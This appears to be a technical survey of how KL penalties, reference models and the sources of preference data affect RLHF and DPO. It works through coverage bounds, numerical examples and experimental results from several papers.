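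Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference model writes with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and let $\beta = 1$. All three are equally good, but nobody labelled the third. The reward model gives it a score of 5 and gives the others 0. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ gives weights of 0.50, 0.49 and $0.01 \times e^5 = 1.48$, so the third response receives 60% of the probability.

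Now suppose people labelled the third response many times and the reward model correctly learned its true reward of 3. Its weight is $0.01 \times e^3 = 0.20$, so it receives only 17% of the probability. The penalty holds back this response even though it has plenty of data, and fails to block the response that has none.

Anchoring to the data-generating policies would reverse the outcome. In the table, those policies never produced the third response in the unlabelled case, and they produced the three responses 30%, 30% and 40% of the time in the labelled case.

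| Anchor of the penalty | Share of the third response: unlabelled, wrongly scored 5 | Share of the third response: well labelled, correctly scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 17% |
| Data-generating policies | 0% | 93% |

Raising $\beta$ doesn't separate the two cases. At $\beta = 3$ the overrated response's share falls to about 5%, but the good response's share also falls, to 2.7%. The formula uses only the reference probability, which is the same in both cases, and the score, which is higher for the overrated response.

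The data-generating policies still aren't a better anchor in general. If weak models or careless people wrote some of the responses, a penalty anchored to $\mu$ would pull the policy toward their writing, much as a poor behavior policy does in offline reinforcement learning. Developers also often can't compute $\mu$. And a reference probability of 1% may be informative, for instance if the response is ungrammatical in a way the reward model misses. The reference model indicates which text is normal, and the example shows only that this differs from which text has labels.

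### A prior, or a speed limit

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can express. In the example, a likelihood ratio of 148 to 1 raises a response's probability from 1% to 60%.

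On this reading, the penalty would be useful even if the reward model were perfect, because the best policy would otherwise put all its probability on the highest-scoring response and lose the reference model's variety. The best policy under the penalty can still write every response that the reference model could, and only the probabilities change.

In the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, the reference model is a prior over responses, not over rewards. A reward score of 5 therefore gets the same weight whether a thousand labels support it or none do. A statistician who doubted the reward model would give the unsupported score less weight, but the RLHF objective has no term for that doubt. The Bayesian reading explains what the penalty computes without showing that the penalty guards against extrapolation error.

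*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a weakness in the prior itself, using a base policy that is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted demonstrator. In a new situation, the imitator can't rule out many actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it gives them meaningful probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. Preventing near-maximal reward seeking in this setting requires a fairly tight limit on KL, and the limit can be loosened only extremely slowly as the imitator gets more training data. The 1% in the example might likewise reflect the model's uncertainty about what people write rather than anything they wrote.

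Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, has given a different reason for the penalty. He is mainly interested in it because it keeps the policy exploring and makes the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. He regards staying close to the original distribution as something of a hack, and thinks developers should try to capture what they care about in the reward and then optimize that reward.

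The two reasons lead to different advice. A reward model can keep up with a changing policy only if it receives new labels. Christiano's second reason is therefore weak when the labels are fixed, because slowing the policy only delays its exploitation of the same errors. That reason also doesn't require the reference to be the original model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers commonly keep the reference fixed to limit overoptimization, and analyzes resetting it to the current policy at each round instead.

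Resetting the reference model to the latest policy lets reward errors build up and makes them harder to undo. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward model stays the same, the policy after $k$ rounds with resets is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, as if the developers had divided $\beta$ by $k$. In the example, a second round raises the overrated response from 60% to 99.6%. Suppose instead that new labels arrive after the first round and correct its score to 0. The next optimum returns the response to 1% if the developers kept the original reference model, but leaves it at 60% if they reset it, because the new reference model already overuses the response. New labels would have to push its score below the others' to reduce its share.

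Training runs also stop before reaching the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen KL distance from the reference model. This fits the view of the penalty as a limit on how far the policy moves better than it fits the Bayesian reading, because a policy that stops early may not be close to the posterior.

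### What the data has to cover

In offline reinforcement learning, coverage is the standard way to state how much the data must include. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage from single-policy coverage. All-policy coverage means that the data covers every policy the learner could choose. Under single-policy coverage, the data only has to cover one policy well for the learner to do at least as well as that policy. Algorithms with no built-in protection against overestimation typically need all-policy coverage.

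Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage*, applied these ideas to RLHF and DPO. They treat a response as a single action and, for their main results, assume that the reference model wrote the labelled responses, so $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their name for the all-policy condition is global coverage. It holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$,

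$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

In the example with three responses, the worst case is a policy that always writes the third, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}} = 1/0.01 = 100$. The number is much larger for real responses. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$.

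Their partial coverage condition puts the same kind of limit on the ratio, but only for policies within a given KL distance of the reference model. Their theorems bound how far each trained policy falls short of the optimum, under the true reward and with the KL penalty included:

$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \text{RLHF: } O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

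Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model, and $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the constant for partial coverage. The constant is needed because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. In the example, the reward model is wrong by 5 on a response with probability 0.01, so its average squared error is only 0.25. If the labelled data never includes that response, the error on the data is zero.

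For DPO, global coverage is necessary as well as sufficient. To see why, suppose the reference model writes two responses half the time each and never writes a third, and that people like the two equally. The DPO loss depends on

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

If training lowers both probabilities from 0.50 to 0.45, or even to 0.05, this difference remains zero and the loss doesn't change. The probability they lose goes to the third response. The reference model gives that response a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite even though the loss is as low as it can be.

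Song and colleagues' formal version is stricter, because it requires the implicit reward of each labelled response to be close to its true value, not just the difference between the two. This rules out a drop to 0.05 but still allows a small drop, and any probability given to the third response makes the divergence infinite. The zero is an idealization, since a language model normally gives every sequence some probability. If a tiny probability replaces the zero, the divergence is finite but can still be large.

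RLHF avoids this failure because it samples from the policy during training. The KL penalty is an average over $\pi$'s own responses, so if the policy starts to write the third response, the samples will include it and the penalty will apply to it. Song and colleagues prove that if learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the final policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. Without this limit on rewards, the guarantee could fail, because the reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high score. They consider the limit reasonable because developers routinely normalize rewards, and point out that DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

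It is less clear how much weaker partial coverage is in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the KL divergence is 20. A policy that always wrote the 100-token response would have a divergence of 69, so the condition excludes it. A policy that wrote it a quarter of the time and otherwise behaved like the reference model would have a divergence of about 17, which the condition allows. That policy makes the response $3 \times 10^{29}$ times as probable as the reference model does, so the partial constant is at most about four times smaller than the global one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded, so they assume that $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is reasonably small. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats the warning for a similar condition.

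The preprint of *The Importance of Online Data* calls global coverage unrealistic in practice, while the conference version says only that practice might sometimes violate it. For exact responses, the arithmetic supports the preprint's stronger wording. The paper also analyzes coverage of features shared between responses. With this kind of coverage, DPO can raise the probability of good responses that appear in no labelled pair. This is a more realistic account of how a neural network learns, but it again makes the result depend on how well the model generalizes.

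To test the role of sampling, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and adds a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, computed on the current policy's own unlabelled responses. They compared it with plain DPO on summarizing forum posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 25.2 and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.2%. With 2.8 billion parameters, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 45.1 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 48.4%. These results confirm that plain DPO drifts further and that controlling the drift helps. They don't show that poor coverage caused DPO's lower win rates, because Song and colleagues didn't vary coverage.

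### DPO depends on how often each pair appears

Song and colleagues show that a policy with an accurate implicit reward can be far from the reference model, but not that DPO training would produce that policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out this gap in the coverage argument and shows that the policy that minimizes the DPO loss can be wrong even when the reference model covers every response equally.

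The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so it can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, the model is misspecified, and DPO fits the closest reward the network can express. Closeness is measured by a sum over pairs of responses, each weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result then depends on the policies that generated the data, even though they do not appear in the formula for $\pi^*$.

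Their example has one prompt and three answers with rewards equivalent to 1 (fair), 2 (best) and 0 (bad). The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the fair, best and bad answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where the answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising the probability of the fair answer lowers that of the best one, so the policy can't express the true reward.

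If almost all comparisons are between the fair and the bad answer, DPO fits that pair and increases $\theta$. The table shows how the result depends on which pair dominates the dataset, for $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data. The last row is for RLHF with the same policy and the true rewards.

| Training | Fair | Best | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mostly fair against bad | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
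| DPO, mostly fair against best | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, mostly best against bad | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.75 |
| RLHF with true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the first row, every label follows the true preferences, yet training makes the best answer the least likely of the three and leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. More data of the same kind would not help. The policy in the third row has a higher average reward than the RLHF policy only because it moves further from the reference model than is optimal under the objective.

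The comparison somewhat favors RLHF because it assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards. A real reward model also has limited flexibility, and its fit would depend on the mix of pairs. Still, a separate reward model can learn which answer is best even if the policy can't fully act on it, whereas in DPO the policy's limits restrict what it can learn about preferences. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to loosen this restriction, and report that their method, AuxDPO, consistently agreed with held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Their theory covers only policies that stay near the reference model, so it doesn't predict the size of the effect after a long training run.

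### When the reference model wrote the pairs

The comparison with offline reinforcement learning works best when developers sample both responses in each pair from the reference model. Then $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the KL penalty is behavior regularization in the full sense. Hao and colleagues observe that the data then automatically covers the best policy $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ gives positive probability to exactly the responses the reference model could write. Data from any other source has to cover everything the reference model might write, including responses a good policy would rarely use.

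The formula for $\pi^*$ also limits how uneven the coverage can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response is more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable under $\pi^*$ as under the reference model. That is a factor of 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. This limit applies to each response separately, so it is much stronger than a limit on the KL divergence. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the corresponding factor for rewards at every token, $e^{H/\beta}$ for $H$ steps, and attributes it to earlier work on text generation.

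In the example, the reference model writes the third response 1% of the time, so 300 samples would miss it only about 5% of the time. People would probably have judged it, and their judgments would have corrected the false score of 5. Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so for them the same reasoning applies to kinds of response, such as those that contain an invented citation. A kind that accounts for one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses could easily be missing from a small dataset. To make up half of the policy's output, it would have to score $9.2\beta$ higher than the rest. That would be a large error with $\beta = 1$, but it is less than one point with $\beta = 0.1$.

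Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the limit on probability ratios to prove a guarantee for standard RLHF with no added pessimism, the deliberate lowering of uncertain estimates that offline algorithms often use. They fit the reward to stored pairs and take the best policy under the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of pairs that suffices to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum is

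$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\; C\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance of failure. The constant $C$ measures how well the data covers the reference model. It is the largest value, over all pairs of responses, of the pair's probability under the reference model divided by its probability in the data.

If the data matches the reference model exactly, $C = 1$. If the data-generating policies generated the third response ten times less often than the reference model does, $C$ rises to 100, because the ratio counts both responses in a pair. If they never generated it, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound therefore weakens as the mismatch between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ grows, while the RLHF objective leaves this mismatch out.

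It also shows that the penalty does more than the example with three responses suggests. Without the penalty, the best policy may put all its probability on one response, and the ratio has no fixed limit. But the protection depends heavily on $\beta$. Going from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the number of pairs the upper bound requires by about 660 million. Training may need far fewer, but the bound offers no practical assurance when $\beta$ is small.

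Liu shows that the concern is not just a product of loose bounds. He studies an estimator that fits a model to data from the reference policy and then treats its estimates as exact. With a small $\beta$ and many rarely seen actions, this estimator can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value, even when the data covers the best policy well. If thousands of actions appear only once or twice, some will have estimates that are too high by chance, and a weak penalty lets the policy concentrate on them. A pessimistic version avoids this failure. The result assumes observed rewards and no generalization between actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a reward model that learns from comparisons of text. Other theorists have proposed replacing the KL penalty with a stricter one for related reasons.

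The guarantee is weaker still for conversations, even if the reference model took part in every logged exchange. A user's replies make the next state partly random, so the fixed factor of $e^{H/\beta}$ no longer applies. Liu instead proves a power law, in which an event with probability $p$ under the best policy has a probability of at least $e^{-c_1H/\beta}\,p^{\,1+c_2H/\beta}$ in the reference data, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $H$ is the effective length of the interaction. If the exponent were 2, an event that occurs once in 100 conversations under the best policy might appear in the log less than once in 10,000.

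## Where preference data comes from and whether its source matters

The guarantees for a KL penalty are strongest when the reference model generated both responses in every labelled pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF procedure this way, with the supervised fine-tuned model both generating the responses and serving as the reference. The responses in actual datasets come from a wider mix of sources.

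### Who wrote the responses

For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 of them. The summaries of each post came from several sources, including the supervised model, the current policy, various baselines and the person who wrote the post. They wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, but the penalty measures distance only from its reference, the supervised model. A summary in the style of the Reddit users could therefore incur a large penalty even if labelers had compared many like it.

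Many open training experiments use UltraFeedback. Models of different sizes and families generated its responses, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences (Wang, Li et al., 2025, *InCo-DPO*). The dataset dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so a developer who trains Llama 3 on the original pairs has a reference model that generated none of the responses.

The name "UltraFeedback" now covers several sets of responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines the original version, which has four responses per prompt, with a two-response version from the open post-training recipe Tülu 3 and with further responses from Mistral models. In some runs, the model about to be trained also wrote one response in 10% or 20% of the pairs. Other researchers keep only the prompts and have the model they are about to train write every response.

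| Dataset or recipe | Writers of the responses | Source of the preferences | Was the reference model a writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Supervised model, later policies, baselines, Reddit users | People | Yes, one of several |
| UltraFeedback, original | Models of many sizes and families | GPT-4 | No, if it is a Llama 3 model |
| UltraFeedback prompts with new responses (Wang and colleagues) | The model about to be trained | A reward model | Yes, the only one |
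| InCo-DPO (Wang and colleagues) | A stronger model for the first few tokens, then the model about to be trained | A reward model | Yes, after the opening |
| Mixed UltraFeedback (Pan and colleagues) | Several models, plus the model about to be trained | A reward model | Yes, in 10% or 20% of pairs |

Only the oldest dataset in the table records people's choices. The others use a model's judgments, so it is inexpensive to collect responses from new writers and label them.

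### Fitting the reference model to the data

Rafailov and colleagues foresaw that developers would want to reuse public preference data whose source model they don't have. In that case they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big],$$

and use the result both as the reference model and as the starting point for DPO. They present this as a way to reduce the mismatch between the missing source model and its substitute.

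The step brings the anchor closer to the labelled text by raising the probability of responses to which the original model assigned low probability. It requires only one round of supervised training and no new labels.

But the new reference model imitates only the preferred responses, not everything the writers produced. Suppose the writers produced two kinds of answer, A and B, equally often, and people choose A in 75% of the comparisons between them. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws, half the pairs contain one of each, and A makes up 62.5% of the preferred responses. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 3. This raises the probability of A to 75% if DPO starts from the true source model, but to 83% if it starts from the fine-tuned substitute, because the same preferences have already made A more likely in the substitute.

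Fine-tuning also adds no information about responses outside the dataset. The new reference model will write its own answers, which nobody has judged. If the dataset had a dozen writers, the model learns a blend of their preferred answers that may not resemble any of them.

### A model's own responses against a stronger model's

Wang and colleagues compared sources of preference data directly. For each prompt, they sampled five responses, either from the model they were about to train or from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues call the data from the model being trained on-policy, but the responses come from the starting model, not from the policy as it changes during training. Both versions therefore use only fixed data.

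The pairs from Qwen gave clearly better results with a lightly post-trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Wang and colleagues call this model "Mistral-Base", although it had already had supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that unfamiliar text does less harm to a model with so little post-training, so the higher quality of Qwen's responses determines the result.

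The order reversed for two models with full instruction tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.6% to 48.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when it trained on its own responses and to 46.9% when it trained on Qwen's. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, it rose from 21.2% to 35.2% and 35.1%, respectively. The table below shows a larger difference for Gemma-2-9B-it. The reward column gives ArmoRM's average score for the training responses.

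| Training pairs for Gemma-2-9B-it | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Written by Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen's responses, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Opened by Qwen, finished by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Written by Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |

The consistency weight measures how typical a response is of the model being trained. Each token's score is its probability divided by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position, and the weight is the geometric mean of these scores over the response. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability is 0.82, so the likely token scores 1.10 and the unlikely one 0.12. A model's own responses usually average above 0.9.

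The table allows a better comparison than Qwen against Gemma alone, because those two differ in both quality and familiarity. The three sets that Qwen helped to write have almost the same reward, and their results improve as the text becomes more typical of Gemma. The last two sets are almost equally typical of Gemma, and the one with the higher reward scores 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Both quality and familiarity therefore seem to matter.

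The set with Qwen's openings is the main proposal of *InCo-DPO*. Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens, and the model in training writes the rest. Wang and colleagues tuned the opening length and training settings for this method, but took the settings for Gemma's own responses from earlier work. They also sampled the method's responses at a lower temperature, which makes the text less random. At the same temperature as the fully on-policy set, the method still scored 70.6 on AlpacaEval 2, so temperature explains only part of its lead.

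"Quality" here means the score from a reward model. One prompt was a request to describe an event in which the writer had a positive effect on someone's life. Gemma's reply that it is a language model without personal experiences scored 0.08. Given the opening "A few years ago", it generated a fictional story about tutoring a girl named Sarah, which scored 0.23. Some of the measured gain in quality may come from invented answers like this one.

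The differences between sources are also small compared with the effect of training. Qwen's pairs and the models' own pairs both raised scores by 13 to 26 points, while the gap between them was at most 2.6. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so if each judgment were a coin toss, a score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Llama's gap of 1.2 could therefore easily be chance. Gemma also did better with its own responses on two other sets of prompts, by 0.3 and 3.7 points, but a smaller Gemma model with 2 billion parameters did 0.3 points better with Qwen's. The choice of outside model mattered more, since Gemma scored 65.9 after training on responses from Llama-3.3-70B and 57.2 after training on those from Athene-70B.

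### When the writer predicts the label

Wang and colleagues also tried pairs in which Qwen always wrote the chosen response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. They kept only pairs in which Qwen's response had the higher reward, yet the results were worse than with pairs the model wrote itself. They suspect that fixing which model wrote which response disturbed the overall distribution of preferences.

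A theorem from Pan and colleagues suggests a more specific cause. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

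The result doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold. The ratio replaces the exponentiated reward, so anything more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones counts as good.

Suppose that Qwen opens 30% of its responses with a phrase that has no value, and the model in training opens 3% of its own that way. If Qwen writes all the chosen responses and the model writes all the rejected ones, the phrase is 10 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected. With $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the model's use of the phrase from 3% to 30%, matching Qwen's rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of 10 is raised to the tenth power, and nearly every response opens with the phrase. If Qwen had written both responses in every pair, the phrase would be equally common on both sides, and DPO's loss would not favor changing its frequency.

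### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues used the theorem to argue that the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones. Training on two very different sets of rejected responses can produce similar policies if the sets differ only in text that the writers of the chosen responses rarely produce.

They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from Tülu 3 that had only had supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they gathered five responses and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. On the UltraFeedback prompts, they first kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 with the second-worst response as the chosen one to 36.5 with the best. They then kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, and the scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. Before preference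 training, the model scored 12.7.

Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues built pairs to separate these effects. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7. This is strong evidence that the gap itself contributes little. The experiment doesn't completely separate quality from source, because the responses came from several models and the better tiers may contain more text from particular models.

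The experiments with on-policy data were more limited. The model wrote eight new responses to some of the prompts, and the one with the highest reward was paired with the original chosen response. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% of the pairs this way raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2. With poorer chosen responses, the score rose from 25.8 to 27.7, but the 25.8 appears to come from a run with even worse chosen responses. Compared with the run of matching average quality, which scored 26.7, the gain would be 1 point. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies good data but doesn't make up for bad data. They avoided larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data could destabilize training, so their results don't show how a fully on-policy dataset would perform.

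These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Gemma's own responses raised its score by 20 points because the chosen one was the best of five. Selecting among a model's own responses can provide better chosen responses without using a better model, but only up to the quality the model sometimes reaches.

Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, which is the first step of the workaround in the original DPO paper. Fine-tuning alone scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 36.5, but DPO did better on tests of instruction following (77.4 against 74.1) and truthfulness (62.2 against 57.1). The workaround may therefore deliver much of the benefit of the preference data before DPO begins, especially if the writers of those responses were stronger than the model being trained.

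### When the reference model favors the rejected response

A reference model can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs pessimistic. They define the reference margin as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

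and the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ in the same way. The DPO loss depends on $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and each pair's weight in the update is $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$, so the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one. Training has raised the policy margin to −1, where the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable. But the pair's weight has already fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, so the policy learns little more from it. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the pair's weight to 0.73. They shorten the name to HyPO, which is also the name of an unrelated method by Song and colleagues.

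Whether DPO stops too early depends on the objective. If people choose the better response 88% of the time, its reward lead is 2 points, and the best policy under the KL penalty has a margin of −3 + 2 = −1. The policy in the example has then reached the optimum of the RLHF objective. Hybrid-DPO in effect ignores the lower probability that the reference model gives the chosen response, which makes sense if that probability is low because of unfamiliar wording rather than a real fault.

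Pessimistic pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues computed the margins for the UltraFeedback training pairs under three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even for the best of these, which had already trained on preferences, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic. This doesn't show that the outside writers are the cause, because about half of all pairs would be pessimistic whoever wrote them if a model's probabilities had nothing to do with people's preferences. The calculation also adds up log-probabilities over all tokens, so longer responses tend to get lower totals. If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is 50 tokens longer has a log-probability about 35 lower, however good it is.

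The remedy nevertheless helped in a direct comparison. With the same starting model and data, Hybrid-DPO scored 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3% for DPO. The share of held-out pairs where the trained model gave the chosen response a higher probability rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but that figure includes a stronger reference model and an extra margin in the loss. They didn't vary who wrote the pairs, so the result shows the harm from a poorly matched anchor, not the effect of the data's source.

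### Many writers and a separate anchor

When several policies generated a dataset, offline reinforcement learning keeps the learned policy close to their combined behavior. A combined policy could be defined for a preference dataset in the same way, but RLHF and DPO measure distance from the reference model, which may have generated all of the dataset's responses, a few percent of them, or none.

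Learning from another agent's data also appears to do less harm with language models than in offline reinforcement learning. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two simulated robots, and the one that learned only from the other's experience did much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, learned almost as much from Qwen's responses as from its own. DPO does not learn bootstrapped values, so it lacks the mechanism that made the second robot perform poorly. A stronger model's responses can also be good enough to offset their unfamiliarity to the model being trained.

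All three training studies used DPO or its variants, in which the stored responses convey the preferences and are also the text whose probability training changes. Standard RLHF uses them only to train the reward model, and the policy then learns from responses it writes itself. Part of the advantage of familiar text may therefore be specific to DPO. In standard RLHF, the source of the data matters because it affects how accurately the reward model scores the policy's own responses.

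## Tests of reward models on responses unlike their training data

In standard RLHF, the reward model scores text that the policy has just written and nobody has labelled. These scores would be useless for training if they were as arbitrary as the offline learner's estimate of 5 for the unlogged action in state B. To check whether they are, researchers have tested reward models on paraphrases, translations, text about unfamiliar subjects and deliberately strange text.

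### How a score carries over to new text

An explicit reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation, $h(x,y)$. The added output multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y).$$

Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so they also get similar scores. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step affects a response outside the data. If training adjusts only the weights $u$, a step on a labelled pair changes the score of another response $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, by

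$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The new response enters the formula only through its representation, so it need not share a single word with the labelled ones.

Suppose people chose "yes", represented as (1, 0), over "no", represented as (−1, 0). "Certainly" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "nope" is at (−0.8, 0.6). With $\eta g = 0.1$, the gradient step on this comparison raises the score of "certainly" and lowers that of "nope" by 0.16 each, although the data contains neither word.

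Reward models and robots' value networks both generalize between similar inputs, but a reward model already has useful representations from pretraining. A robot's value network usually starts from random weights, so it has to learn which actions are similar from the logged data alone.

The same formula shows that transfer through representations helps only as far as the representations separate good responses from bad ones. A correct proof and a proof with one wrong sign may have almost the same representation, and would then get almost the same score.

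### Reward models applied to other languages

Translation is a convenient test because it changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to align models that write in another. They tested summarization in six languages and dialogue in three, starting from multilingual models. To raise the reward, they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Judges compared the results with the output of the supervised model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

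For some language pairs, human judges preferred the aligned model's output more than 70% of the time. In summarization, best-of-n sampling had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 pairs of different languages, with the language model PaLM-2-L as the judge. Training a new reward model on translated preference data gave 57.5%. PaLM-2-L's judgments matched people's in 62% to 69% of comparisons, about as often as people agree with one another on such tasks.

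The average gain is modest, but arbitrary scores would have produced none. The test is also more demanding than measuring accuracy, because both methods select high-scoring responses and so tend to select overrated ones.

A reward model trained on another language sometimes gave better results than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to favor particular words of its own language, which a policy writing in another language rarely uses and so can't exploit. In support, they found that word counts alone explained 65% of the variance in scores when the reward model and the text shared a language and 63% when they didn't, though this difference is too small to settle the matter.

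In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model for English summaries lost when they translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they were right.

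| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
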